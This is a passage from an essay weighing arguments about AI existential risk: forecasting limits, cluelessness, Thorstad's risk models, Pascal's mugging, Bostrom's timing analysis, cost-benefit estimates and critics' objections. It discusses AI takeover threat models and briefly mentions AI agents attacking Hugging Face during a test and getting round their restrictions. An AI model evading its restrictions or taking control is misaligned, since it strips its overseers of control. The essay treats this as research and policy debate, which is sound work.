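Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, which makes their record hard to judge, since being right half the time is good for someone who claimed to be 50 per cent sure but terrible for someone who claimed 90. There was usually no simple rule to compare them with, so a long list of successes might only mean that the questions were easy. Few forecasters had much reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their predictions. When one method seemed to beat another, the studies were seldom designed in a way that could show why. Muehlhauser adds that Tetlock's forecasters answered carefully prepared questions, while a foundation has to make hurried guesses about things that have no history.

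He concludes that we can learn little from the record about whether long-range forecasting works. The newer forecasts about existential risk are more precise, but nobody can score the ones for 2100 yet, and the forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares them to opinion polls.

A deeper problem is that even a perfect archive of old predictions would contain no direct test of the claim longtermists need, that an act will improve the far future. All these forecasters were predicting whether something would happen. To support the longtermist claim, one has to predict the difference between two histories, one with the act and one without it, and only one of them will take place. In 2022 Tetlock could look up whether Pakistan had tested a bomb, but not how the world would have turned out if some treaty of 1997 had failed.

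### Lenman's objection

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used our ignorance of such effects against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong only because of its consequences. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an online essay, explains that he divides consequences into visible ones, which we have some way of knowing about, and invisible ones, which we don't. A forum post that shares the title of his paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

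1. We have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be.
2. So we have no idea which acts consequentialism gives us reason to do.
3. But an adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us.
4. So consequentialism is not an adequate theory.

The difficulty of predicting far-future effects is also a problem for people who reject consequentialism because, as Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), every plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. The public case for acting on AI gives them a great deal of weight.

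Greaves shows how quickly unseen effects accumulate. Suppose you stop on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This makes both of you slightly later for the rest of the day, and it delays people whose paths you cross by a few seconds. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and their descendants go on to do then follows partly from your decision to stop. The benefit to the old lady is tiny compared with these effects.

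The good and bad effects of an act won't roughly cancel out. The sum of a long series of random effects tends to drift further from zero, and we can't know in which direction. Someone who tosses a coin, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, will on average be about 8 steps from the start after 100 tosses and about 80 after 10,000, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

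### When uncertainties cancel and when they don't

She denies that this stops us from choosing well, because we can still compare expected values. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might walking past her. If both acts are equally likely to produce the dictator, he doesn't affect which has the higher expected value, and helping is better because the old lady crosses safely. Todd (2021) gives the same answer to people who say that a child whose life you save might become the next Hitler. The child might also become the next Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist whom Todd credits with saving hundreds of millions of lives.

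This relies on a principle of indifference, that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to expect one than another. A known fault of the principle is that its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If you know nothing about the colour of a book someone is about to take from a shelf, you might give "red" a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not red, or one tenth, because you can think of ten colours. Lenman rejects the principle. Greaves thinks that some restricted version must be right, since we rely on it whenever we trust the result of a medical trial. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), admits that we can't defend the principle independently but argues that without it we would have to give up practical reasoning altogether.

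Other cases are harder, and Greaves calls them complex. In these we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better, some reason to think the same of the alternative, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is a charity that saves lives at low cost by giving out bed nets to protect children from malaria. The nets also change the size of the population, because the children grow up and have children of their own, and because parents may have fewer babies when more of them survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images, so we can't assume that they balance.

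*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a short reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction between easy and hard cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. But even if she is right about the easy cases, lecturers' proposals about AI are hard ones.

### Slowing AI as a test case

Suppose a group of governments could delay the most powerful AI systems by ten years. Nearly everyone born afterwards would be a different person from those who would have been born without the delay, and their lives would have different effects. The same is true of any large policy, and it gives no reason to expect good or harm. Greaves's reply to Lenman addresses these effects.

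A ten-year delay in building advanced AI would give researchers longer to work out how to align powerful systems and governments longer to prepare. If the first superintelligence fixes the direction of the future, it may matter a great deal that its builders understand what they are doing. But the delay might give the lead to developers who ignored the rules and cared less about safety. Humanity would also go ten more years without whatever help advanced AI might give against pandemics or other dangers. Enforcing the delay might require governments to monitor and control the world's computing power, and a later government could use the same controls to stay in power permanently.

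Each of these is a reason to expect a systematic effect in one direction. None is a mirror image of another, and there is no agreed way to add them up, so slowing AI meets all three of Greaves's conditions. Informed people disagree. Christiano told his Toronto audience that we should probably slow down, while Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would probably increase existential risk.

Some effects of a slowdown are easier to predict than others, though. Over the next ten or twenty years, people can collect evidence on whether rival developers are catching up and whether companies are spending the time on safety, and they can correct the policy if it goes wrong. They have no such evidence about what kind of civilisation would exist in five hundred years if the slowdown worked.

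### Ripples on a pond

The effects of our actions may fade over time. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever we had done. J. J. C. Smart later wrote that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". If they were right, we could judge an act by its effects over the next few decades, without counting its effects on the trillions of future people.

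Greaves's story about the old lady refutes the claim that an act's actual effects fade over time, since the number of people whose existence depends on your stopping goes up with each generation. But for most acts, the effects we can predict do fade. You know that the old lady will get home safely tonight, but you have no idea whether the world of 2300 will be better because you stopped, so you can treat that effect as zero when you calculate expected value. Somebody who wants to help people in the far future therefore has to find an act whose effects stay predictable for a very long time.

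Longtermists answer that preventing extinction has predictable effects on the far future. If humanity dies out in 2050, it will still be extinct in 2150, and a million years after that. Predicting this requires no knowledge of the politics or technology of the intervening centuries. The lasting effects of an education policy or a tax cut are harder to predict, because a later government can reverse it.

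This is a good reply to Moore and Smart, but it covers only half of the comparison. We know that humanity has no future after extinction, but we know much less about what happens if extinction is avoided. People who survive AI this century may die out in the next one from some other cause, and if every century brings its own danger, the effect of preventing extinction from AI would fade after all, though perhaps slowly. The survivors' future might also be bad, so the argument from permanence needs a separate judgement that the futures we would be saving are good on balance.

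AI makes the comparison harder still. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would leave no civilisation on Earth, but an AI that took over would still be there afterwards. It might fill the galaxy with factories, with beings that suffer, or with beings whose lives go well. We would then be comparing two long futures with little idea of what either contained.

A government deciding whether to slow AI, fund research, or do nothing must guess how each choice would change the odds of extinction. The permanence of extinction doesn't make those odds easier to estimate, but it does mean that someone already confident that survival would be good has to predict only whether a policy makes extinction less likely over the next few decades. That is still difficult, though it is closer to the questions Tetlock's forecasters answered than to predicting what the world will be like in the year 3000.

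### Choosing without knowing

One response is to settle on a best guess and act on it. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* defends ordinary expected-value reasoning in this way, and the orthodox theory of probability agrees that a rational person always has some figure in mind. Suppose you think there is a 52 per cent chance that slowing AI would improve the far future by some huge amount, V, and a 48 per cent chance that it would make it worse by the same amount. The expected gain is

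0.52V − 0.48V = 0.04V.

If V is the value of trillions of lives, 0.04V outweighs any loss to people living now, so you should favour slowing down. But if you had said 48 and 52, the result would be −0.04V, and you should oppose it just as strongly. On this approach a lecturer can still argue from the far future to a policy, but the policy may depend on a difference of four percentage points that the lecturer cannot defend, and the audience ought to be told so. Trammell (*Simplifying cluelessness*, 2019) thinks that the orthodox tools can't handle cases like this, even for people who don't accept the more complicated theories of probability that philosophers have proposed for them.

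Those theories replace the single probability with a range. Someone might put the chance that slowing AI is good in the long run at anywhere from 45 to 55 per cent, so the expected gain is anywhere from −0.1V to +0.1V. Greaves considers three rules for choosing in such cases. On a permissive rule, you may choose any act unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range, so you may slow AI or not. On a strict rule, you may choose an act only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so both choices are wrong. On the third rule, there is no fact about whether you may slow AI. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

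None of the three rules supports the claim that we must slow AI for the sake of the far future. Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness" uses the permissive rule to challenge longtermism in general, and concludes that we have no convincing decision theory that fits a longtermist outlook without playing down how uncertain we are. A speaker who accepts ranges can still call it reasonable to work on AI risk for the sake of future generations, but can't say that people who prefer to work on something else are mistaken.

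Greaves isn't sure how worried to be about this problem. Choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine also involve good arguments on each side and no common scale for weighing them, yet most of us manage to decide without feeling paralysed. That is some comfort, although the stakes in those decisions are far smaller than the trillions of lives claimed to be at stake in the far future.

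Another approach is to look for acts that seem good from many points of view. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), argues that Lenman is too pessimistic, because we have statistical reasons to think some patterns of action tend to have better results than others, even when we can't trace the results of a single act. For AI, this might favour independent testing, public reports of accidents, and hotlines between governments over a dramatic attempt to stop all research. These measures would help whether the danger came from a runaway machine, criminals, or careless companies.

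The weakness of this approach is that we learn which patterns work by watching them, and we have not watched any for a thousand years. Even safety testing could backfire if it made people confident enough to build something more dangerous, and Cappelen and his co-authors expect developers to respond to any extra safety in this way. Calling an act robustly good means that it does well in the futures we have thought of. That is a reasonable basis for a policy that costs little, but a weaker one for a very expensive policy.

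When we can't tell which act would help people in the far future, we could also decide on other grounds. Distant people could still count, and according to the forum post on Lenman, invisible consequences still matter in principle. An AI catastrophe within a few decades would kill or disempower people who are alive now. The relevant forecasts are poor, but they cover a period in which forecasters have sometimes shown skill.

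Losing the argument from the far future would weaken the public case less than it sounds, since most of the lecturers hardly mention the far future. But they could no longer treat the harm from delay as negligible, as Bostrom's arithmetic allows. They would have to show that slowing down reduces the danger enough to justify delaying medical progress.

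## From a possible catastrophe to a reason to act now

Someone who believes that AI might destroy humanity still has to decide how much to give up to prevent it. Philosophers usually approach this through expected value, and with numbers as large as Bostrom's, almost any reduction in risk seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Most lecturers make the simpler argument that we shouldn't risk a mistake nobody could correct.

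### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, challenged the expected-value argument on its own terms, letting future people count as much as we do. He started from a model by Ord and another researcher, Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity has a chance of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on, so the expected value of the whole future is

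v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, this comes to 4v, so we should expect only four centuries' worth of the future, even though it could last for ever.

Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Survival brings this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The policy therefore gains

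f × r × v/r = f × v.

The gain from reducing this century's risk does not depend on r, because r cancels out. If r is 20 per cent and f is 10 per cent, the risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent, and the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r is 2 per cent, the same proportional cut removes only 0.2 percentage points but protects a future ten times as long, so the gain is again 0.1v. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v.

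If we compare cuts of equal percentage points instead, a cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk from 20 to 19 per cent gains 0.05v, while lowering it from 2 to 1 per cent gains 0.5v. A speaker who tells an audience that the world is extremely dangerous may therefore be weakening the case for protecting the far future. Thorstad finds that two obvious ways to repair the case don't help much. If the value of each century grows with the square of its number, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth this century still gains only 4.5v. If the value of each century stays constant but the policy cuts the same risk by a tenth in every century from this one on, it gains five-ninths of v.

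But 0.1v is still a large amount. Eight billion people living for a century make 800 billion years of life, and a tenth of that is 80 billion. Thorstad assumes that the best global health charities can save a year of life for roughly $100, and at that price the gain would justify spending $8 trillion. He is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else, so that even a minute reduction outweighs all other good works. In this model, lowering the risk by one part in a trillion is worth less than one year of one person's life, and lifting a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

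### Why the danger would have to end soon

The gain is much larger if the risk drops after this century. If it falls to 0.01 per cent per century and stays there, the future after this century is worth nearly 10,000v. The same 10 per cent cut then gains 0.02 × 10,000v = 200v, two thousand times as much as before. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will be very low before long. The idea comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined that every civilisation goes through a dangerous period after it invents powerful technology, and that some survive it.

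The period also has to be short. If it lasts for N centuries, people who survive this one must survive N − 1 more, each with a 20 per cent risk, so the gain shrinks by a fifth with each extra century. The table shows the value of a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | If later risk is 0.01% | If later risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200v | 2v |
| 2 | 160v | 1.6v |
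| 5 | 82v | 0.9v |
| 10 | 26.9v | 0.4v |
| 20 | 3v | 0.1v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of the coming weekend and can expect a long life afterwards. That person should spend a lot on getting through the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time left.

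So the argument needs a reason to expect the risk to fall about two-thousandfold within a few centuries. This is hard to justify, because people who think the risk is high usually attribute it to new technology, and there will be more of that later. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that neither explains how this would make us so much safer. If wisdom means that countries act together for everyone's benefit, for example, a country with 5 per cent of the world's people would act for the benefit of about twenty times as many people as before, far short of a two-thousandfold change.

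He thinks more highly of an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from technology itself. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also send one towards it. And countries tend to spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to others.

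Settling other planets would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be unlikely to let a colony on Mars stop it.

The remaining argument is that AI itself would end the danger. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might detect new viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and sets it aside as too complicated to settle there. This is a serious gap, because the argument is the one most likely to appeal to people who fear AI. They already believe that AI could become powerful enough to defeat humanity, and such a system would presumably be powerful enough to police it. But the protection would have to last for thousands of centuries, and an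 authority that could stop every dangerous project could also be a permanent tyranny. The argument is also awkward for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence for ever, since a ban would leave humanity in the dangerous period.

The time of perils hypothesis can support the argument even if we aren't sure it is true. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. The expected gain from the same policy is then 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 20v. To bring the value back down to an ordinary level, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is extremely improbable, and his objections to particular arguments for it don't show that.

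### Three mistakes in the arithmetic

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines figures published by longtermists, including Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more people over the next billion years, and 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸. The calculation works only if this seemingly tiny cut gives humanity a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the full billion years. To have even that chance, humanity would have to keep the risk in each of ten million centuries to about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

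The mistake is to use the total risk over all time when people today can change only the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. Keeping the total low would also depend on later generations. If our generation runs a one in ten risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion programme to make biological catastrophes 1 per cent less likely would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved, in the most favourable of their three models. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20 per cent per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, it costs between $250 and $1,000, which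 makes it less cost-effective than the best health charities. The same correction applies to AI, since people who survive it may still die in a pandemic or a nuclear war.

The third mistake is to assume there will be as many people as the available space can hold. The philosopher William MacAskill has pictured 5 × 10¹⁶ future people. But the average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is already too low to keep the population stable. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66 worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about two million times fewer than MacAskill pictured.

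Thorstad makes the same correction to a model by Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, money spent on survival does more good than money spent on global health if extinction risk stays below about 1.3 per cent per century. If each new colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone leaves to settle the next, the limit falls to about 0.15 per cent.

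The first two corrections are hard to dispute. The third depends on birth rates staying low for many centuries, and nobody has shown they can make that kind of forecast. It also leaves out digital minds, which someone could copy in huge numbers. Thorstad accepts that anyone who values digital minds will get a different answer, but adds that such a person might care more about protecting those minds than about protecting humans.

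### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he keeps raising the offer until the fortune, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, is worth more than the wallet. He can always name a bigger fortune, so a person who simply maximises expected value seems bound to hand it over. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that we should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any amount of doubt. It is a problem for expected value reasoning in general, because a tiny probability of a vast payoff could dominate every choice.

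In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see Pascal's reasoning in the case against AI, which holds that if extinction is unimaginably bad because of everyone who would never live, then preventing it must always come first, however unlikely it is. They accept weighing a harm by its probability, and grant that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of living people would justify drastic measures and that governments would have to consider stopping AI development. But they argue that nobody has good grounds for the 1 per cent figure.

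A 1 per cent risk of death is too large to count as a Pascal's mugging. No airline would sell tickets for a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, and no passenger who knew the risk would call that refusal fanatical. But a speaker accused of Pascal's mugging can't answer just by stating a higher probability, because a mugger could do that too. The probability needs some support, and the support for p(doom) figures is weak.

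The chance that a particular act prevents the catastrophe also matters. Even if AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, a listener who gives $100 to a research group might lower that chance by only one part in a trillion. If the listener then multiplies this reduction by 10³⁸ future minds to show that the donation outweighs every other cause, the reasoning is very close to the mugger's. A large government programme is different because it might plausibly lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

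One way to tell the cases apart is to count only people alive now. Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million of today's eight billion people in expectation, which is a good reason to act. Cutting it by one part in a trillion would save less than a hundredth of a life. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save about 80 lives, which is well worth doing but doesn't outweigh every other choice.

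### Precaution and the burden of proof

Lecturers usually argue from the difference between two kinds of mistake, rather than by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the harm it would do. If we hold back a technology that would have been safe, we can still build it later, but if we release one that kills everybody, nobody can undo the mistake. They conclude that people who don't know which kind of technology they have should wait. They also argue that those who want to build it should have to show that it is safe, as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it, and that the rest of us shouldn't have to prove it dangerous.

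Physicists have faced a similar demand over experiments that some people feared might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* asks how small the chance of disaster would have to be for such an experiment to go ahead. The answer depends on how much future people count. If the Earth supported about ten billion people for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, ten million times the number alive at once. Anyone who gives those lives full weight has to demand a risk ten million times smaller than someone who counts only people alive today would.

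Requiring developers to prove their systems safe is reasonable, but the standard can be so high that nobody could ever meet it. A drug trial can go wrong without endangering anyone except the volunteers. Nobody knows how to contain a trial of a superintelligence that well, and if building one were the only way to prove it safe, requiring proof first would amount to a permanent ban. A more workable rule would require stronger evidence as systems become more capable, and would stop developers who couldn't provide it.

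Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect those who want restrictions to justify them, but both sides rely on much the same principle, that nobody should leave other people seriously worse off without good reason. A company can do this by releasing a dangerous system on people who never agreed to the risk, and a government can do it by banning a harmless system that people would have benefited from. To choose between the two sides, somebody has to estimate how large each harm is, and for some people the harm from waiting is permanent too.

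### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom once calculated that a small gain in safety would be worth ten million years of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist and gets a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will soon die without it, and he rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette.

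His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the figure would be about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. This doesn't mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. It means that a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages out at slightly more than a certain 40, and few people would take that bet.

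The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life, the threshold drops to 33 per cent. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the original calculation gives about 44 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same discount rate but assumes the benefit of AI is economic growth of 30 per cent a year. In its main scenario, society should develop such AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. People who are already comfortable gain less and less from extra wealth, so it justifies less risk to their lives than a much longer life might. Whether we should accept a high risk from AI therefore depends a great deal on whether it would stop people ageing, and nobody knows whether it would.

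In practice the choice is when to launch, because safety research may make a later launch less dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is now 20 per cent and each year of research cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. Waiting a year raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 84 per cent, a relative gain of 5 per cent. In Bostrom's simple model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, so waiting is worth it. After three years the risk is about 10 per cent, and the gain from another year no longer makes up for the deaths. Bostrom's own tables mostly recommend delays of less than ten years, or none when the risk is low.

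But an annual death rate of one in 40 is too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, under 0.8 per cent of the world's population. With that figure, the wait in the example would be about eight years instead of three. So a delay of several years can be the right choice even on a view that ignores future generations, and even if superintelligence would abolish death from disease and old age.

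The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient decides for himself, but a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, including children who can expect 70 more years without it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Developers who are old or ill might want to go ahead before it is in most people's interest.

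The mathematician Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding AI up, and calls that position abhorrent. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader predicted that people would quote its calculation as a vague endorsement of haste, even though it assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view as a whole, and thinks of it as one part of a more complicated ethics. In a preface to the online version, he says he had planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of existential risk too, but left that out because of length.

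For many cases, Bostrom recommends developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. The pause would let researchers study the system they are worried about. The plan assumes that they could keep it under control during the pause, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar worry about restrictions in general. Careless developers might take the lead, for example. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe a problem that arises without restrictions. If several developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it. The charge that restrictions raise the risk is therefore stronger against a voluntary pause by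 careful companies, which worsens this problem, than against a rule that binds everyone, which reduces it. Soares's proposal would also sacrifice fewer benefits than a general halt, because it leaves medical AI alone.

### How much action living people can justify

Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave the far future out of the argument. Most voters have only limited concern for whether future generations exist, and an argument from trillions of future lives "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for roads and medicines, justifies much more action than governments take now.

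To show this, they combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war, and get a 17 per cent risk that a disaster will kill at least five billion people within a century. If the risk is the same in each decade, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The AI part of this estimate is somewhat too high, because Ord's 10 per cent includes futures in which people lose control but stay alive.

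Economists put a price on such risks by looking at what people will pay to avoid small chances of death. If someone pays $500 to remove a one in 10,000 chance of dying, that implies a value of $5 million per life. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which is about a lawsuit to stop a particle collider, uses that value. The table applies it to a policy that cuts the risk from AI over the next decade by a tenth, for three estimates of that risk. It counts only the 340 million people now living in the United States, and it spreads the risk forecasts for 2100 evenly over the decades until then.

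| Estimate of extinction from AI | Risk per decade | Worth to each person | Worth to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | $240 | $80 billion |
| Median AI expert, 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | $2,000 | $660 billion |
| Hinton, 10% within a decade | 10% | $50,000 | $17 trillion |

The last row stretches the method too far, since most people couldn't pay $50,000. But in the first row, even the superforecasters' low estimate would justify spending tens of billions of dollars if that would cut the risk by 10 per cent. A programme with only a one in ten chance of working would still be worth $8 billion. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. It also calculates that at a risk of about 1 per cent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption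 every year to avoid it.

Spending money on testing or research is easier to justify than a pause, because it delays nobody's medical treatment. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 62 million deaths that it could have prevented, and would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives. If the risk is only 0.38 per cent, as the superforecasters estimated, no delay could lower it by that much. If it is 10 per cent, a delay of up to about 13 years would be worth it if it removed the whole risk. If AI at first prevented only a tenth of deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million preventable deaths, and lowering the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points would save as many lives.

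The case for some measures does depend on the far future. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a refuge built to help civilisation recover from a disaster, which would do little for most people alive today. They think governments should fund refuges only as far as present voters are willing to pay, and that a policy that made no further appeal to future generations would still reduce existential risk by nearly as much as a strongly longtermist one.

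## Objections that the warning is a distraction, a myth or an ideology

A critic can object to the public case without disputing any of its five steps. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" complained that doomsday talk benefits technology companies and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Both complaints could be true even if AI did threaten humanity's survival.

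Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that critics usually make such objections in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts rather than in academic journals. They turned three of the most common objections into formal arguments and found all three unconvincing. Risto Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns against the danger that the critics play down, and published the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause AI development for six months. His affiliation doesn't make the paper's reasoning wrong.

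### Distraction from present harms

The argument runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, helps AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

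These harms include misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a better explanation for this than warnings about extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes in September 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models later that month.

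They also reject the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. But they accept that there may be some trade-off. Removing bias from training data, for example, could reduce present harms and do nothing to prevent a takeover. They show that the critics haven't proved their claim, but not that it is false. Even if ChatGPT started the investment boom, the warnings could still have added to it.

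Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the claim. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

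The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely. One result did suggest distraction, because people in the second experiment who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, those who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

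These experiments measured public concern after people had read a few headlines, not how funders divide their money or how regulators and legislators divide their time, which is what many of the critics are complaining about. People can be highly concerned about both dangers, even though money and staff time devoted to one are unavailable for the other. Swoboda and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that interest in the subject had held steady or grown. But he could not observe how much funding those organisations would have received if nobody had been warning about extinction.

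*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risk deserves some attention, but questions whose livelihoods people in rich countries have in mind when they call it the most important risk. A survey of Americans and Britons can't settle that objection. Misinformation was already doing damage in Kenya before today's language models existed, and the paper expects AI's immediate effects to be much greater in the global South.

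Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulation has to deal with both and decisions made now may limit what people can do later. That is a good reason not to treat the two as rivals, but, as he acknowledges, somebody still has to decide how much to spend on each.

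### Human failings as the real danger

On this view, we should worry about reckless developers, gullible users and malicious governments, and can leave superintelligence aside:

1. AI can threaten humanity's survival only in combination with human failings, such as ignorance, recklessness, malice or bad regulation.
2. If so, we can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
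4. If we can reduce the threat by doing what we should do anyway, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover.
5. So there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that reducing human failings would prevent a lot of harm. They mainly object to the fourth premise, because we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, one could call OpenAI's failure to isolate its agents a human failing. But to correct it, the company has to study how AI agents get around their restrictions, which is research into loss of control.

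The first premise also risks being too broad. Suppose several research groups each work carefully, but their results turn out to be dangerous in combination. A defender of the argument can call this a failure of coordination, and so a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the premise is true of all technology and doesn't help anybody decide what to do.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun disagree so strongly about the danger that at least one leading expert must be badly wrong. This is a reason for caution, but it applies equally to the experts who would study takeover scenarios.

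### Chances to intervene

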